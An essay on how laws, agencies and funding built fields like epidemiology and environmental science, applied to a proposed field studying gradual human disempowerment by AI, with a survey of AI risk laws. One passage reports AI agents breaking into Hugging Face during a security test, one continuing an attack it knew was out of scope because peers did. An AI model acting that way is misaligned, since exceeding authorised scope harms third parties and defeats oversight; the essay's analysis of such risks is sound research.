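# Institutional conditions that let technical fields form around social goals

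## What a technical field is, and what society-level AI alignment would study

Epidemiology, environmental science and market design are technical fields that grew up around social goals. A social goal is an outcome that people want for a whole population but that no single person can deliver, such as health, clean air or a fair allocation of school places. A technical field is a line of work with shared measures, methods that people can teach and check, and a steady supply of jobs. Many social goals have never had one. Since early 2025, some AI researchers have argued that society-level AI alignment needs this kind of work too. Its goal is to keep the economy, the state and culture responsive to people as AI takes over work and decisions in them. So far it has arguments and proposals, but little that an outsider would recognise as a field.

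Recognising a field is difficult. In the introduction to a history of modern epidemiology, Hakosalo, Parhi and Sailo (2023) collected the dates scholars give for the discipline's birth, which range from the seventeenth century to the later twentieth. Sometimes one scholar gives two dates. Hakosalo and colleagues suspect that these scholars had different things in mind and shared no criteria for a mature discipline.

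A few questions can help an outsider judge whether a technical field exists. Do two practitioners who have never met measure the same thing in the same units? Could a newcomer learn the method from a textbook, and could someone else catch the error if the newcomer applied it wrongly? Does anyone advertise jobs for people who can do it? Is there a journal whose referees know the methods? Epidemiology met these criteria one at a time. According to Hakosalo and colleagues, demand for the knowledge appeared in the first half of the nineteenth century and a profession in the second half. The first two chairs were established in the 1920s, in London and at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Departments, doctoral programmes and specialised journals mostly came after the Second World War, about a century after the demand appeared.

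### The three fields in outline

Epidemiology serves the health of populations. Epidemiologists can calculate how much more often a disease occurs in people with some exposure than in people without it. In a cohort study, they follow both groups and compare the rates of new cases. If 30 in 10,000 exposed people fall ill each year and 10 in 10,000 unexposed people do, exposed people have three times the risk. In a case–control study, they start with people who have the disease and people who don't, and compare their past exposures. British practitioners had a society by 1850, but the academic discipline has existed in its present form since the late 1940s.

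Environmental science aims to keep air and water clean and ecosystems alive. In one standard calculation, scientists use a chimney's height, its rate of emission, the wind speed and the stability of the air to predict how much of a pollutant people will breathe at a given distance downwind. Chemists, ecologists and meteorologists had worked on parts of the field for decades before it became recognisable under its own name in the 1960s and 1970s.

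Market design is a branch of economics that aims to allocate things fairly and efficiently, often where money cannot or should not decide who gets what. One of its procedures assigns pupils to schools so that no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Each pupil applies to a first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and the rounds continue until no school rejects anyone. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published this procedure in 1962, but market design became a recognisable field only in the 1990s, when economists helped design auctions of radio spectrum and rebuilt the system that matches new American doctors to hospitals.

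### Five institutional conditions

All three fields had help from outside. An institutional condition is a standing arrangement outside the research itself that creates demand, money, posts or data for it. Five recur:

- A legal mandate is a law that obliges someone to measure, predict or report something, and it makes work for whoever can do that competently. The standard example is the environmental impact statement, the written forecast of environmental effects that US law requires before major federal actions.
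- A dedicated agency is a public body with its own scientific staff and responsibility for one social goal, and it can offer careers and keep a question alive for longer than a grant lasts.
- A funder can pay for research and training in the years before anyone will buy the results.
- Data infrastructure consists of records that someone collects by routine, in a common format, and that outsiders can use, so that strangers can test each other's claims on the same numbers.
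- A paying client is an organisation that buys an analysis or a design because it must act on the result, which gives researchers an income and an early warning when a method fails.

These arrangements can also distort a field's work. Capture occurs when the party that pays for research or regulation, or is subject to it, shapes it, and a field with one rich client is vulnerable to this. It is also unclear whether the five conditions cause fields to grow. Laws and agencies may arrive only once a science is already useful, and some subjects had several of the conditions and still failed. The answer matters most to field-builders, the people and organisations that deliberately try to make a young field grow.

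### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Most technical work on AI alignment has the narrower aim of intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its user or developer wants. Developers pursue it by, for example, training models on people's ratings of the models' answers or on feedback that other models generate from written principles. Intent alignment failed, for example, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it.

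Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if developers fix this, people could still lose control of their societies. They use the title phrase for a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on. They use "alignment" broadly, for the degree to which any system, whether an economy or a chatbot, satisfies what humans want. Today's institutions are fairly well aligned in this sense, and they begin their argument by asking why.

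Institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is implicit: institutions cannot run without people. This second mechanism is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have taken around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy things because firms need their labour and pay for it. Firms then supply what people want, such as coffee, whether or not anyone in the supply chain cares about them. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that keeps human staff and human oversight out of principle loses ground to competitors that do not.

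Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who orders something monstrous has to find humans willing to carry it out. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend on its citizens even less. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

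The argument about culture is the most speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of culture, that limit weakens, and ideas could spread even if they do people no good.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one only moves the problem to another institution. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the extreme one, they cannot hold on to land, energy and food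 because machine competitors use those resources more profitably.

Every step in this chain can happen while each AI system does what its operator asks. A company's AI cuts the company's costs, and a ministry's AI drafts the ministry's rules. Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not compose, meaning that a guarantee about each part does not carry over to the whole. His evidence includes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the published constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiment also involved only a handful of agents in a simulated business, so its results may not apply to an economy.

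### Who would end up with the power?

Many critics accept that labour gives people leverage but dispute what would follow from losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that even if wages vanish, income would flow to the human owners of shares, land and data centres. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. If intent alignment works, the owners would have honest and very capable advisers to warn them of trouble. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the dominant states, which is few enough to strike a deal. The essay concludes that the plausible versions of gradual disempowerment end in a familiar danger, either extreme concentration of power in a few people or AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Its rough guess is that a world where every human loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than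 those two outcomes.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit replied that ownership depends on the state to enforce it, so an economy of pure owners relies more on the state than an economy of earners does. People can also lose power while keeping their titles. Britain still collects its revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit's main argument is that he expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, which would leave the humans at the top rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, that would amount to a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight it.

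Another commenter objected that English kings lost power because Charles I was executed and later monarchs gave way with that in mind, rather than through quiet drift. This seems right, and it weakens the royal analogy, but it does not settle whether the people at the top of a large institution steer it or serve it. On that question, the critic and Kulveit offered only examples. The critic thinks Xi, Trump and the heads of the laboratories steer, while Kulveit thinks such people are often closer to servants of the organisations they lead.

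Much of this disagreement does not affect the case for a field. An economy responsive to forty people fails the goal of responsiveness nearly as badly as one responsive to nobody, and the same measurements would reveal both failures. The essay's stronger argument is that a gradual problem becomes visible gradually, so it may be better to wait until then and study it with the help of more powerful AI. The history of epidemiology is evidence against waiting, because a century passed between the demand for the field and the creation of its departments. AI could greatly shorten the research, but it is less clear that it would speed up the passing of laws or lead ministries to publish their records.

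### Would societies sit still?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that counteracts it. Technological upheaval has repeatedly produced organised resistance, from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who fought for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to absorb AI at different speeds and under different rules, whereas the gradual scenario assumes a single global decline. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could set off a social rupture before the technology arrives and change the technology's course. He calls this a social singularity.

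The original paper discusses resistance more than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and countries that hold back will lose to those that do not, and that automated policing could make protest futile. But these are claims about the strength of competition, and the paper gives no estimates for them. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before anything erupted. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform. It also gives researchers something to study, because they can compare countries if those countries diverge.

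### What there is to study

Kulveit and colleagues list candidate measures for such a comparison. Statisticians could count AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Other researchers could track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, or the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether citizens can still follow them. The paper acknowledges that many societal systems have no external reference point for judging how aligned they are. Researchers also have no agreed unit of human influence comparable to the deaths that epidemiologists count.

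Early measurement has begun with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots. It connects these patterns to the larger argument through competition, because teams of humans and AI may outcompete people working alone well before autonomous AI does, and their output may already reflect human values less well. How to extend this work from users to institutions is still an open question.

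The subject does worse on the other tests. For methods, Kulveit and colleagues call for fundamental research into "ecosystem alignment", the upkeep of human values and agency in systems that mix people and machines, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan. Researchers have since proposed projects in response, but these are not yet methods that a student can learn. On jobs, one of the original authors estimated in a follow-up post that probably fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously, and said it is hard to pitch as a grant proposal because it falls between disciplines. Readers quote and dispute that post in the comments on *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. European Union law has a related concept, systemic risk, which means a risk from the most capable AI models that can affect society as a whole. It is unclear whether this creates work for people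 who study institutions.

Epidemiology would have failed most of these tests in 1850. It had no chairs or departments, but it had a learned society, a recent cholera epidemic, and public authorities that wanted its answers. Which of the five conditions does society-level AI alignment have, and which would somebody have to build?

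## Laws that oblige someone to measure or predict

A law can make people pay for knowledge they would otherwise do without, and epidemiology, market design and environmental science each gained from one. An English act of 1836 set up the registration of deaths that early epidemiologists worked from, and a US act of 1993 authorised spectrum auctions, which were a large early job for market designers. Environmental science allows the best comparison, because two very different US mandates became law on the first and last days of 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to forecast how their major projects will affect the environment. The Clean Air Act requires a numerical limit on each of the main air pollutants. Both laws created work for scientists, but they made more progress on the much narrower question raised by the Clean Air Act.

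### A forecast for every major project

By 1969 members of Congress had introduced more than 40 bills and resolutions to declare a national policy for the environment or set up a body to study it. Lynton Caldwell, a professor who advised the Senate committee behind the successful bill, thought a declaration alone would achieve nothing. He recalled in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Caldwell 1976) that he worried officials could ignore a statement of good intentions without consequence, and that opponents could even vote for it to prevent anything from happening. At a hearing on 16 April 1969 he recommended requiring agencies to include an evaluation of environmental effects in their own proposals. He called this kind of provision "action-forcing".

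The resulting clause, section 102(2)(C), created the environmental impact statement, which agencies must prepare for major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the likely effects, the harm that the agency cannot avoid, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and the resources that the project would commit irreversibly. The agency must show the statement to other agencies and the public, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option.

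Two neighbouring clauses are less famous but matter more for a technical field. One requires agencies to use the natural and social sciences together in their planning, and the other requires them to develop methods for giving proper weight to environmental values that nobody has yet quantified.

Agencies were slow to comply. The Act created a small White House body, the Council on Environmental Quality, to oversee it. The Council's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1974) reports that most agencies at first claimed the law did not apply to them, or at least not to most of their programmes. Failing that, they thought their administrative staff could simply write the statement once a project was ready for approval. This changed in April 1970, when a court stopped the Secretary of the Interior from issuing permits for a road to serve the planned Trans-Alaska oil pipeline until he had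 met the Act's requirements. Even then, agencies often wrote a statement only after a member of the public challenged them for not having one.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, accepted that the National Environmental Policy Act required it to write environmental statements, but then adopted rules that limited their effect. Its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. At hearings announced before 4 March 1971, 14 months after the Act took effect, people could raise only environmental questions about radiation. If another agency certified that a plant met that agency's environmental standards, the board could not investigate further. If a builder already had a construction permit, the commission would postpone environmental review until the builder applied for an operating licence.

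Opponents challenged these rules in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, decided in July 1971, the court distinguished the Act's flexible goals in section 101 from its strict procedures in section 102. Judges can rarely overturn a decision just because they would have balanced the goals differently, but they must overturn one that an agency reached without a full and honest weighing of the environmental effects. The court also rejected the idea that hearing boards could wait for objectors, because it thought it unrealistic to expect that someone with enough information, energy and money would always turn up.

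At the time, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) concluded that the ruling was a warning to every other federal agency too. The commission decided not to appeal and immediately needed more experts. According to the Council's 1974 review, it had been spending about half a person-year on each environmental review and now spent between two and five. At those rates, the work for the 120 plants and other nuclear facilities waiting for new or expanded reviews rose from about 60 person-years to between 240 and 600. Within four months some 200 people were working on the reviews, in teams that normally included specialists in ecology, hydrology and meteorology as well as several kinds of engineer.

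The commission could move this fast because it already had environmental scientists, on its own staff and at three of its laboratories, who had worked on radioactive materials. It also published a guide listing the information a company must submit, from the effects of site preparation to alternative sources of energy, so the companies needed experts too. As a result, builders redesigned cooling systems and water intakes, fitted fish screens and rerouted transmission lines. The Council had an interest in presenting the law as a success, but these are specific, physical changes to the plants.

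The same pressure led to shared procedures. At first, nobody knew what counted as a major action, when to write the statement or how to forecast the consequences. The Council issued guidelines in 1970 and expanded them in 1971, 1972 and 1973, drawing on court decisions and on what agencies had learned. It judged that most of the early confusion was over by the summer of 1973.

Lawsuits kept pressure on agencies to comply with the Act. Caldwell explained that its drafters had not trusted the executive branch to enforce it, so they tied the impact statements to the Freedom of Information Act, which opened them to outsiders. At the same time, judges were relaxing the rules on who could sue the government. Citizens and organisations filed 189 lawsuits under the Act in 1974 and still filed about 100 a year two decades later, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, the Clinton White House's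 review of the Act's first 25 years. By then more than 25 American states and nearly 90 countries had used the Act as a model.

In a less willing agency, the resulting jobs could be few and have little influence on decisions. The National Park Service's *Preserving Nature in the National Parks*, a history of science in the parks, recounts that the service believed it already managed them properly and thought it should be exempt. In September 1972 its planning and design centre in Denver had six scientists for this work, three of them less than full-time. They had about 120 impact statements to prepare in the coming year and 75 more to contribute to. By an optimistic estimate, this would take 1,575 days of work, and the six could supply about 1,200. Much of what they first wrote justified decisions that planners had already made.

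William Gregg, the biologist who built up the Denver science staff, recalled that the Act was the main reason the centre hired scientists at all in the 1970s, but that the service wanted to do little more than avoid lawsuits. Both memories are plausible, because a mandate can create posts in an organisation that does not want them but cannot make its managers listen to the people hired. In the mid-1970s a reorganisation scattered the scientists among teams that architects, engineers and planners usually led. One of the biologists thought this took away the independence they needed to challenge a harmful proposal.

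### A number that needs evidence

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a national standard for each of the main air pollutants. The standard must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Nobody can turn that phrase into a measurable concentration without knowing how different amounts of the pollutant affect the people who breathe it, which is a question for epidemiologists and toxicologists.

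Since 1977, Congress has required EPA to review each standard at least every five years, with advice from an independent committee of seven that includes a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee must also identify what knowledge is missing and describe the research needed to supply it, so each review produces a new list of research questions.

In July 1997, for example, EPA set its first standards for fine airborne particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometres. The National Research Council's *Research Priorities for Airborne Particulate Matter* (1998) reports that epidemiological studies had by then found fairly consistent links between outdoor particle levels and early death, asthma attacks and reduced lung function, but that the biological cause was essentially unknown. EPA estimated that the new standards would prevent about 15,000 early deaths a year.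 The law did not allow it to consider the cost of compliance when setting them.

Congress responded by providing $49.6 million for particle research in a single year, nearly twice what EPA had requested, and ordered the National Research Council to identify what research the money should fund. A committee of 20 experts named ten priorities, including how outdoor monitor readings relate to what people breathe, which components of the particles cause harm, who is most vulnerable, and how to handle measurement error in the statistics. The committee's research plan covered 13 years, ending in time for the review of the standards it expected in 2012.

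This case is limited evidence because epidemiologists found the link before EPA set the standard. The law did not start the research, but it brought much more money and a series of deadlines, and it gave scientists in several disciplines a common list of problems.

A compliance duty can also distort research. EPA planned to spend more on a network to monitor whether regions met the standards than on all particle research combined. The committee warned that this network might not measure the particles' most harmful properties. The official sampling device was likely to lose some nitrates and organic compounds, in amounts that varied with place and season. Data from such a device can show whether a city has broken the law but be of limited use to epidemiologists.

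Narrow laws also fragment research, as the chemist and policy analyst Richard Carpenter pointed out in *The Scientific Basis of NEPA* (1976). He gave the example of sewage sludge, which an operator can burn, bury or dump at sea. A separate law governed each choice, even though each affects the environment as a whole. EPA's research followed the same divisions, with separate work on air and on pesticides.

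### When the science is not ready

Impact statements required far more of ecologists than the air standards did of epidemiologists. *The Role of Ecology in the Federal Government* (Council on Environmental Quality and Federal Council for Science and Technology, 1974), a report by a committee of federal officials and outside ecologists, examined whether ecologists could meet these requirements. In a statement included in the report, Russell Train, who had chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, told the committee that impact statements had created "an almost instant need" for ecological understanding and that existing knowledge was grossly inadequate to meet it.

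The committee also found very few broadly trained professional ecologists, and particularly few who could apply their knowledge to practical problems. The federal civil service had no job classification for ecologists, so agencies usually hired people without the training for jobs that needed ecologists. The committee's 12 recommendations included a core university curriculum, research training grants and a civil service classification. It also wanted a National Ecological Service to bring scattered findings together, but several agencies declined to endorse that proposal.

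Carpenter's paper two years later is the most useful account of what went wrong. In congressional hearings between 1967 and 1969, scientists testified that human activity was seriously damaging nature. Nobody asked whether they had the staff, theories and data to support the decisions the new laws would require, and they did not volunteer the information. Politicians assumed that people who knew enough to warn society also knew enough to diagnose the problem and prescribe a remedy. People could easily make the same assumption about gradual disempowerment, where the warning is well developed but the measures are not.

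Carpenter wrote that ecology had few established principles for making predictions and that results from one site rarely applied to another. Most places had no historical records to serve as a baseline. A team could not arrive at a threatened site and produce useful data in a few months, because good information usually came from ecologists who had stayed in one place for years. That work was tedious, and universities did not reward it. Most impact statements discussed individual species or water quality and contained no data on the ecosystem.

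The mandate had not brought in research money as the particle standards later did. On a broad definition, federal agencies spent $182 million on ecological research in the 1973 fiscal year, but Carpenter thought very little of it went to the analysis of whole ecosystems. Research funding was concentrated on air and water pollutants, which other laws covered. Some agencies did respond to the mandate. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours, raised its spending on ecological research from $6.1 million in 1971 to $11.9 million in 1973, but the Department of Agriculture's spending fell slightly over the same two years.

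Caldwell, writing in the same year, blamed the agencies more than the science. He thought they buried weak projects under a "snow bank" of ecological data, hoping judges would mistake volume for compliance. With some exceptions, he took a very long impact statement as a sign of a dubious project. He thought the statement for at least one project, a lake the Corps planned in Indiana, in effect refuted the agency's own cost-benefit analysis.

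The two explanations are compatible, and the nuclear reviews help separate them. Engineers could predict where a plant's warm water would flow and could do something about it, so the statements about warm water led to new cooling systems. Nobody could predict with much confidence what would happen to the river's whole ecosystem, and an honest agency would have struggled with that as much as an evasive one. Carpenter advised only that analysts fit the method to the data they have, be frank about their confidence, and say which extra measurements would most improve the forecast.

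Ecologists could have improved their forecasts by comparing them with what happened after construction. The 1974 committee recommended such checks for a selection of projects. About two decades later, the Clinton White House's review found that agencies still tended not to collect long-term data on projects' actual effects, or on whether measures to reduce the harm had worked. By then agencies were writing about 500 impact statements a year, down from about 2,000 in 1973, and an estimated 50,000 shorter assessments. The huge number of predictions left unchecked may be the most damaging failure for a technical field, because without checks nobody can tell which methods work.

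### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Courts can also narrow a mandate. In 1978 and 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act's requirements for agencies were essentially procedural, which ended the hope that judges might use the act to block harmful projects on the merits. The Court went further in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the impact statement for covering too little of the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court found the statement sufficient, holding that an agency does not have to analyse the effects of separate projects that others may build and that judges must give agencies substantial deference on how far an analysis should go. The ruling leaves agencies with much less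 reason to pay for forecasts of indirect effects.

The federal government then rescinded the common procedures. These had begun as guidelines from the Council on Environmental Quality and became binding regulations in 1978. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recounts that the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that the Council had never had the authority to issue them. In January 2025, President Trump directed the Council to rescind them. The final rule, the Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), took effect on 8 January 2026. The Act remains in force, but each agency now has to write its own procedures. ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) gave the end of February as the deadline. If those procedures come to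 differ, it will become harder to teach one method of assessment and to compare results across agencies.

Congress may also cut the Act back. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, S. 5653, that would change reviews under this and several other environmental laws. Supporters argue that long reviews delay power lines, mines and other infrastructure, while critics fear that shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts would reduce scrutiny. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November 2026 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). It becomes law only if the House passes it and the president signs it. Because lawsuits first made agencies hire scientists, limiting access to the courts could matter more than shortening the timelines.

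EPA has also reversed a policy under the Clean Air Act, though not the air quality standards described above. In 2009 it formally found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. It based all of its greenhouse gas rules for new vehicles on this "endangerment finding" (EPA 2026, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew the finding and abolished the vehicle standards. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). Massachusetts, California and other states have challenged the repeal, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

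Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found that EPA's final rule relied on legal arguments and did not try to show that the climate science was wrong. A field that depends on a mandate can therefore lose it even if no one has refuted its science.

### What AI law requires

Several laws now require AI companies to assess risks. Whether these laws create work on society-level alignment depends on which risks they specify, and most specify disasters.

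The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition of the risk to be assessed. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 obliges the provider to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks.

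A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet this duty. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control here means people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. This is much narrower than gradual disempowerment, since it doesn't cover cases such as a ministry doing exactly what its software suggests.

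The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. A provider must consider these risks but may conclude that its model poses none of them at a systemic level. Much of the detail goes to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public, so an outside researcher may never learn how the provider reached its conclusion.

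Article 27 of the AI Act resembles an impact statement more closely, because it applies to organisations that use AI. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk systems. Banks and insurers must do the same for some decisions about credit and insurance. The assessment must describe who is affected, what harm might follow and how humans will oversee the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. Even when the duty applies, an office could protect every applicant's rights while its staff gradually lost the ability to run the office without the AI system.

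The other relevant European law is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must do this every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Companies must also pay for independent audits and publish reports of their assessments. Another article gives approved researchers access to data so they can study the same risks. Of all the duties in force, the duty to assess these risks is the most directly relevant to the argument about culture, because recommendation systems already select much of what people read and watch. It does not cover the economy or AI inside government.

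American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes a slow loss of influence because that is not a single incident.

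New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also concentrates on severe physical and financial harm. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will create paid work for people who can check a safety assessment, as the nuclear reviews did for ecologists, though the law's definition of safety will determine what they check.

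Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who must assess what | Does it cover loss of human influence over institutions? |
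|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Providers of the most capable models assess systemic risks | Possibly: the Code's examples include democratic processes and concentration of power |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Enacted; the Commission proposed a delay in 2025 | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems | Only through harm to individuals' rights |
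| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | In force | Very large platforms and search engines assess the systemic risks of their services each year | In part: civic discourse and elections |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers assess catastrophic risk | No: the harm must come from a single incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | No |
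| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large developers have similar duties and undergo annual independent audits | Not as a named subject |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A federal regulator evaluates advanced models, without binding safety standards | Transformer describes no such duty |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A federal regulator must approve an advanced model before release | Transformer describes no such duty |
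| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended harm to third parties | Transformer describes no such duty |

European law therefore offers the best openings, though it does not clearly require anyone to assess gradual disempowerment. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act includes effects on "society as a whole", which is wide enough to cover it, and a determined AI Office could tell providers to assess it. But a provider could reasonably reply that the definition refers to risks specific to the capabilities of the models, while the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from thousands of organisations adopting many models under competitive pressure. No single provider causes that decline or has the data to measure it.

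Environmental assessment had the same problem. The 1974 committee reported that agencies assessed one project at a time, so they could not account for the cumulative effect of many projects in one area. Fifty years later, the Seven County ruling made it easier for agencies to leave out a project's wider consequences. An AI law that covers one model at a time will tend to miss cumulative harm in the same way.

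These laws also have no simple equivalent of the citizen lawsuit against the Atomic Energy Commission, the kind of suit that made American agencies take impact statements seriously. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The European Commission enforces the duties on the largest platforms and on general-purpose models, though citizens can complain to it. If a company writes two vague paragraphs on concentration of power, enforcement depends on an official deciding that the case is worth pursuing.

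Some governments partly address the cumulative problem through strategic environmental assessment, which examines a policy, plan or programme before anyone proposes a specific project. The Clinton White House's review described the practice as early and formative, and said that parts of western Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere had recently adopted versions of it. An AI equivalent might oblige a finance ministry to forecast how its whole automation plan would change the number of decisions that officials still make and understand. This would place the duty on a body that can see the total effect. But Carpenter's objection would apply immediately, because the ministry would have no baseline or tested method and could easily produce paperwork instead of a real forecast.

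## Public agencies with their own scientists

If a finance ministry hired consultants to forecast the effects of its own automation plan, nobody would have the job of checking the forecast five years later or improving the next one. Scientists in a dedicated agency can do both, because they hold permanent posts and the agency is responsible for one social goal. They can also study questions that no single project would pay for, train newcomers on real cases and remember which methods failed. The clearest example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gave epidemiology a regular supply of recruits, although in its first years its staff mostly sprayed houses to kill mosquitoes.

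### From malaria control to epidemiology

During the Second World War, the US Public Health Service ran a programme called Malaria Control in War Areas to protect military bases in the South. On 1 July 1946 its staff became the Communicable Disease Center, on one floor of an office building in Atlanta. According to CDC's account of its first seven decades, the center had 369 employees, of whom only seven were medical officers. In the first year, 59% of the staff worked on eradicating malaria.

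The centre's founder, Joseph Mountin, wanted it to help any state with almost any communicable disease, which required epidemiologists. Alexander Langmuir left Johns Hopkins University in 1949 to lead them. According to a fiftieth-anniversary history (CDC 1996), within months he had set up a disease surveillance programme, which routinely collected reports of disease, analysed them and sent the results to people who could act on them. The reports confirmed his suspicion that malaria, which still took the largest share of the centre's budget, had long since disappeared. A contractor hired to spray houses would have had little reason to check whether malaria was still present.

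Langmuir described the early difficulties in his short 1980 history, *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control*. A year of intensive recruiting brought him two young doctors, who were interested but untrained. He also faced opposition from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, whose scientists had investigated epidemics with great success for half a century and saw no need for a rival. Langmuir's side replied that Congress had told the centre to serve the states. When they asked whether NIH would answer every state's request for help, NIH officials said they would answer "only the interesting ones".

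The two agencies agreed to consult each other before either sent out a team, and the centre was soon answering almost every call. The NIH officials' reply was reasonable for researchers, who are supposed to choose promising problems, but a field also needs people who investigate the dull cases, because that is how they learn what an ordinary outbreak looks like. Langmuir thought even the false alarms were good training.

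### The use of a threat

The centre got its epidemiologists because of concern about biological warfare, a subject Langmuir knew unusually well. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memorandum he wrote decades later, he listed his seats on a top-secret military committee from 1947, an advisory committee to the Army's Chemical Corps from 1949 and a civil defence committee from 1950. The 1947 committee concluded that germ weapons were a distinct threat to the United States.

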